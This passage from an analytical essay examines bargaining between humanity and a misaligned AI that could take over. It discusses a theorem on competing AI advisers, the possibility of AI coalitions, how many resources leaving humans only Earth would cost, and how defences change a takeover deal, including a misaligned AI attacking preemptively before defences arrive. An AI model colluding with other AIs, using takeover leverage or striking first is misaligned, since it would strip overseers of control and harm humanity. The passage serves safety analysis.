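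The proof rests on what would happen if one AI switched to the answers that a perfectly aligned AI would give. In equilibrium no AI gains by this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise either. That average is nearly the same as the user's utility, so the user could not gain much from the switch and must already be doing almost as well as with a perfectly aligned AI.

They also prove that the 2ε limit holds for a user who tests all the AIs and then relies on the best one, without assuming anything more about what an aligned AI could teach. Users who report their beliefs honestly and choose somewhat imperfectly face additional losses from those choices and from mistaken estimates.

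These results depend on competition, as a courtroom example shows. A judge initially thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a defendant is guilty. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, but the judge's utility is the sum of theirs. If each lawyer plans as though the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to win acquittals for all innocent defendants and half the guilty ones, so the judge still makes mistakes after hearing both sides. If each lawyer takes the other into account, the judge can learn the truth.

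It is uncertain whether real AIs would satisfy the averaging assumption. Collina and colleagues show that it probably holds if there are enough AIs whose errors are independent and average out to zero. By their formula, a choice among ten actions in ten possible situations would need about 415 AIs for a 95% chance that ε is below 0.1. Adding more AIs would not remove errors they all share, so Hubinger's objection would apply again.

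Far fewer AIs may be enough if they can be weighted differently. The researchers imitated misaligned AIs by rewording a prompt 100 times, and used each version to judge moral dilemmas or rate films. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version on the dilemmas and more than 70% lower on the films. A simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single version. In small simulations of the competition, users never did worse than the theory predicted, and adding a second AI often produced a large improvement.

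The theorem gives little help against M1 and M2. They can act without asking anyone, whereas the AIs in the model can affect the world only through the user's decisions. In equilibrium, no AI can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but a coalition might. AIs that care nothing for humans would also all gain if humans got less, so their biases would not cancel out as the drug companies' do. The researchers describe the analysis as highly stylised, partly because the user must draw correct conclusions from everything the AIs reveal.

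### Whether a small share counts as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe, as philosophers usually define it, kills everyone or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. If M lets people keep Earth but takes nearly all of space, whether this is a catastrophe depends on how value grows with resources. A bounded view holds that value approaches a maximum. In the table, the bounded view gives humans half of all possible value for the solar system alone:

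| What humans keep | Value proportional to resources | Square root | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solar system | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 |
| The Milky Way | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00003 | Almost 1 |
| 0.3% of everything | 0.003 | 0.05 | Almost 1 |
| 10% of everything | 0.1 | 0.32 | Almost 1 |
| 25% of everything | 0.25 | 0.5 | Almost 1 |

If value is proportional to resources, protection alone is almost exactly as bad as extinction. Even the deal in AI Futures Project's scenario, which leaves humanity "forever foreclosed from three-fourths of its potential", is a catastrophe by this definition, although people live well and settle galaxies. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, that deal loses half of all value, which puts it on the borderline, and a deal for a tenth of all resources falls below it.

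Even if value grows only with the square root of resources, the solar system alone is nearly worthless compared with all the resources available. Someone who would be content with a safe Earth must therefore hold something close to a bounded view, in which value has an upper limit.

These differences affect what people should work on. Suppose one project would raise the chance of protection from 10% to 90% without getting A any more of space, and another would give A a 1% chance of getting everything, up from zero. On the bounded view, the protection project is worth 0.4 and the other 0.01. If value is proportional to resources, the protection project is worth less than 10⁻²⁰, so the other is worth more than a billion billion times as much.

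The table also assigns no value to whatever M does with its share. If M filled its galaxies with minds that lived well, even by accident, much less would be lost. If it filled them with suffering, the humans' quarter of space might not make up for the other three quarters.

### Whether safety work makes deals cheaper

Better alignment and security should improve humans' terms in any later deal, because they reduce what M can expect from fighting. In the example where an AI has a 20% chance of taking over, defences that cut this to 5% also cut its share in a deal from 25% to 10%. The benefit grows if developers keep making misaligned AIs and have to strike a deal with each one. After five deals that each give away 25% of whatever remains, humans would have 24% of all resources left, compared with 59% if each deal gave away 10%.

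Defences can be valuable even when M is almost sure to win. If M has a 99.9% chance of victory and there is a 0.1% chance of ruin, an equal split of the surplus gives humans 0.05% of the resources. If defences lower M's chance to 99% and raise the chance of ruin to 1%, humans' share rises to 0.5%, a gain of 90 million galaxies. But the defences also make ruin ten times as likely if the talks fail.

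Three things can undermine the saving. First, if M is satiable and wants only 1% of resources, the share needed to satisfy it is already so small that better defences hardly change it. Second, if M sees new defences coming, it may attack before they are ready. Suppose its chance of winning is about to fall from 20% to 5%, and a war would destroy a tenth of the resources. By Powell's condition, patient parties would then fight, because the drop in M's expected winnings from war (0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135) exceeds the share that war would destroy (0.1). Developers would be safer if they installed such defences before any AI was capable of attacking. Third, a known policy of giving resources to misaligned AIs could make threats profitable, or give developers a reason to worry less about alignment.

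Some advocates of deals hope that AI companies would invest in safety to reduce what they have to pay M. This works when a company pays with its own money or computers. If the payment is a fraction of all the galaxies, everyone else bears nearly all of it, so the company saves very little by investing in safety.

Alignment work that doesn't fully succeed can still increase what each AI gives humans without a deal. In the earlier table, doubling the weight an AI gives to real human interests from 10% to 20% increased the human share fivefold. This is more encouraging than the all-or-nothing picture of alignment, but it assumes that developers can raise that weight, and nobody has shown how to measure it in an AI far more capable than people.

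### Whether variety among developers helps

Whether people should welcome more developers depends on how often each one succeeds at alignment. If each succeeds only 10% of the time, a misaligned AI is very likely anyway, so more developers add little risk and raise the chance of an aligned AI that could bargain for people. If each succeeds 90% of the time, an aligned AI is already likely, and going from one developer to ten mainly raises the chance of at least one misaligned AI, from 10% to 65%.

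AI Futures Project says the overall effect of this variety is uncertain, because aligned AIs might neutralise the misaligned ones or lose to them. Competing companies may spend less on alignment to keep up, but they may also release powerful AIs sooner, which gives the public and governments more warning. Even if competition makes each AI less likely to be aligned, someone with square-root values could prefer it. To that person, a single AI with a 20% chance of being aligned is worth 0.2, the same as a very large population of AIs in which only 4% are aligned, if there is no war and no threshold.

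Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend several ways to make a multipolar outcome more likely, and say that readers who think a single AI would be safer should do the opposite in each case. But having a variety of AIs doesn't require a race between companies. Hubinger points out that one organisation could build many different AIs. It could train them by different methods, compare them and give none much power until it had some evidence about which were aligned. That would provide some protection against all the AIs sharing the same mistake, without the pressure to move quickly, although the same few people would decide whose interests all the AIs served.
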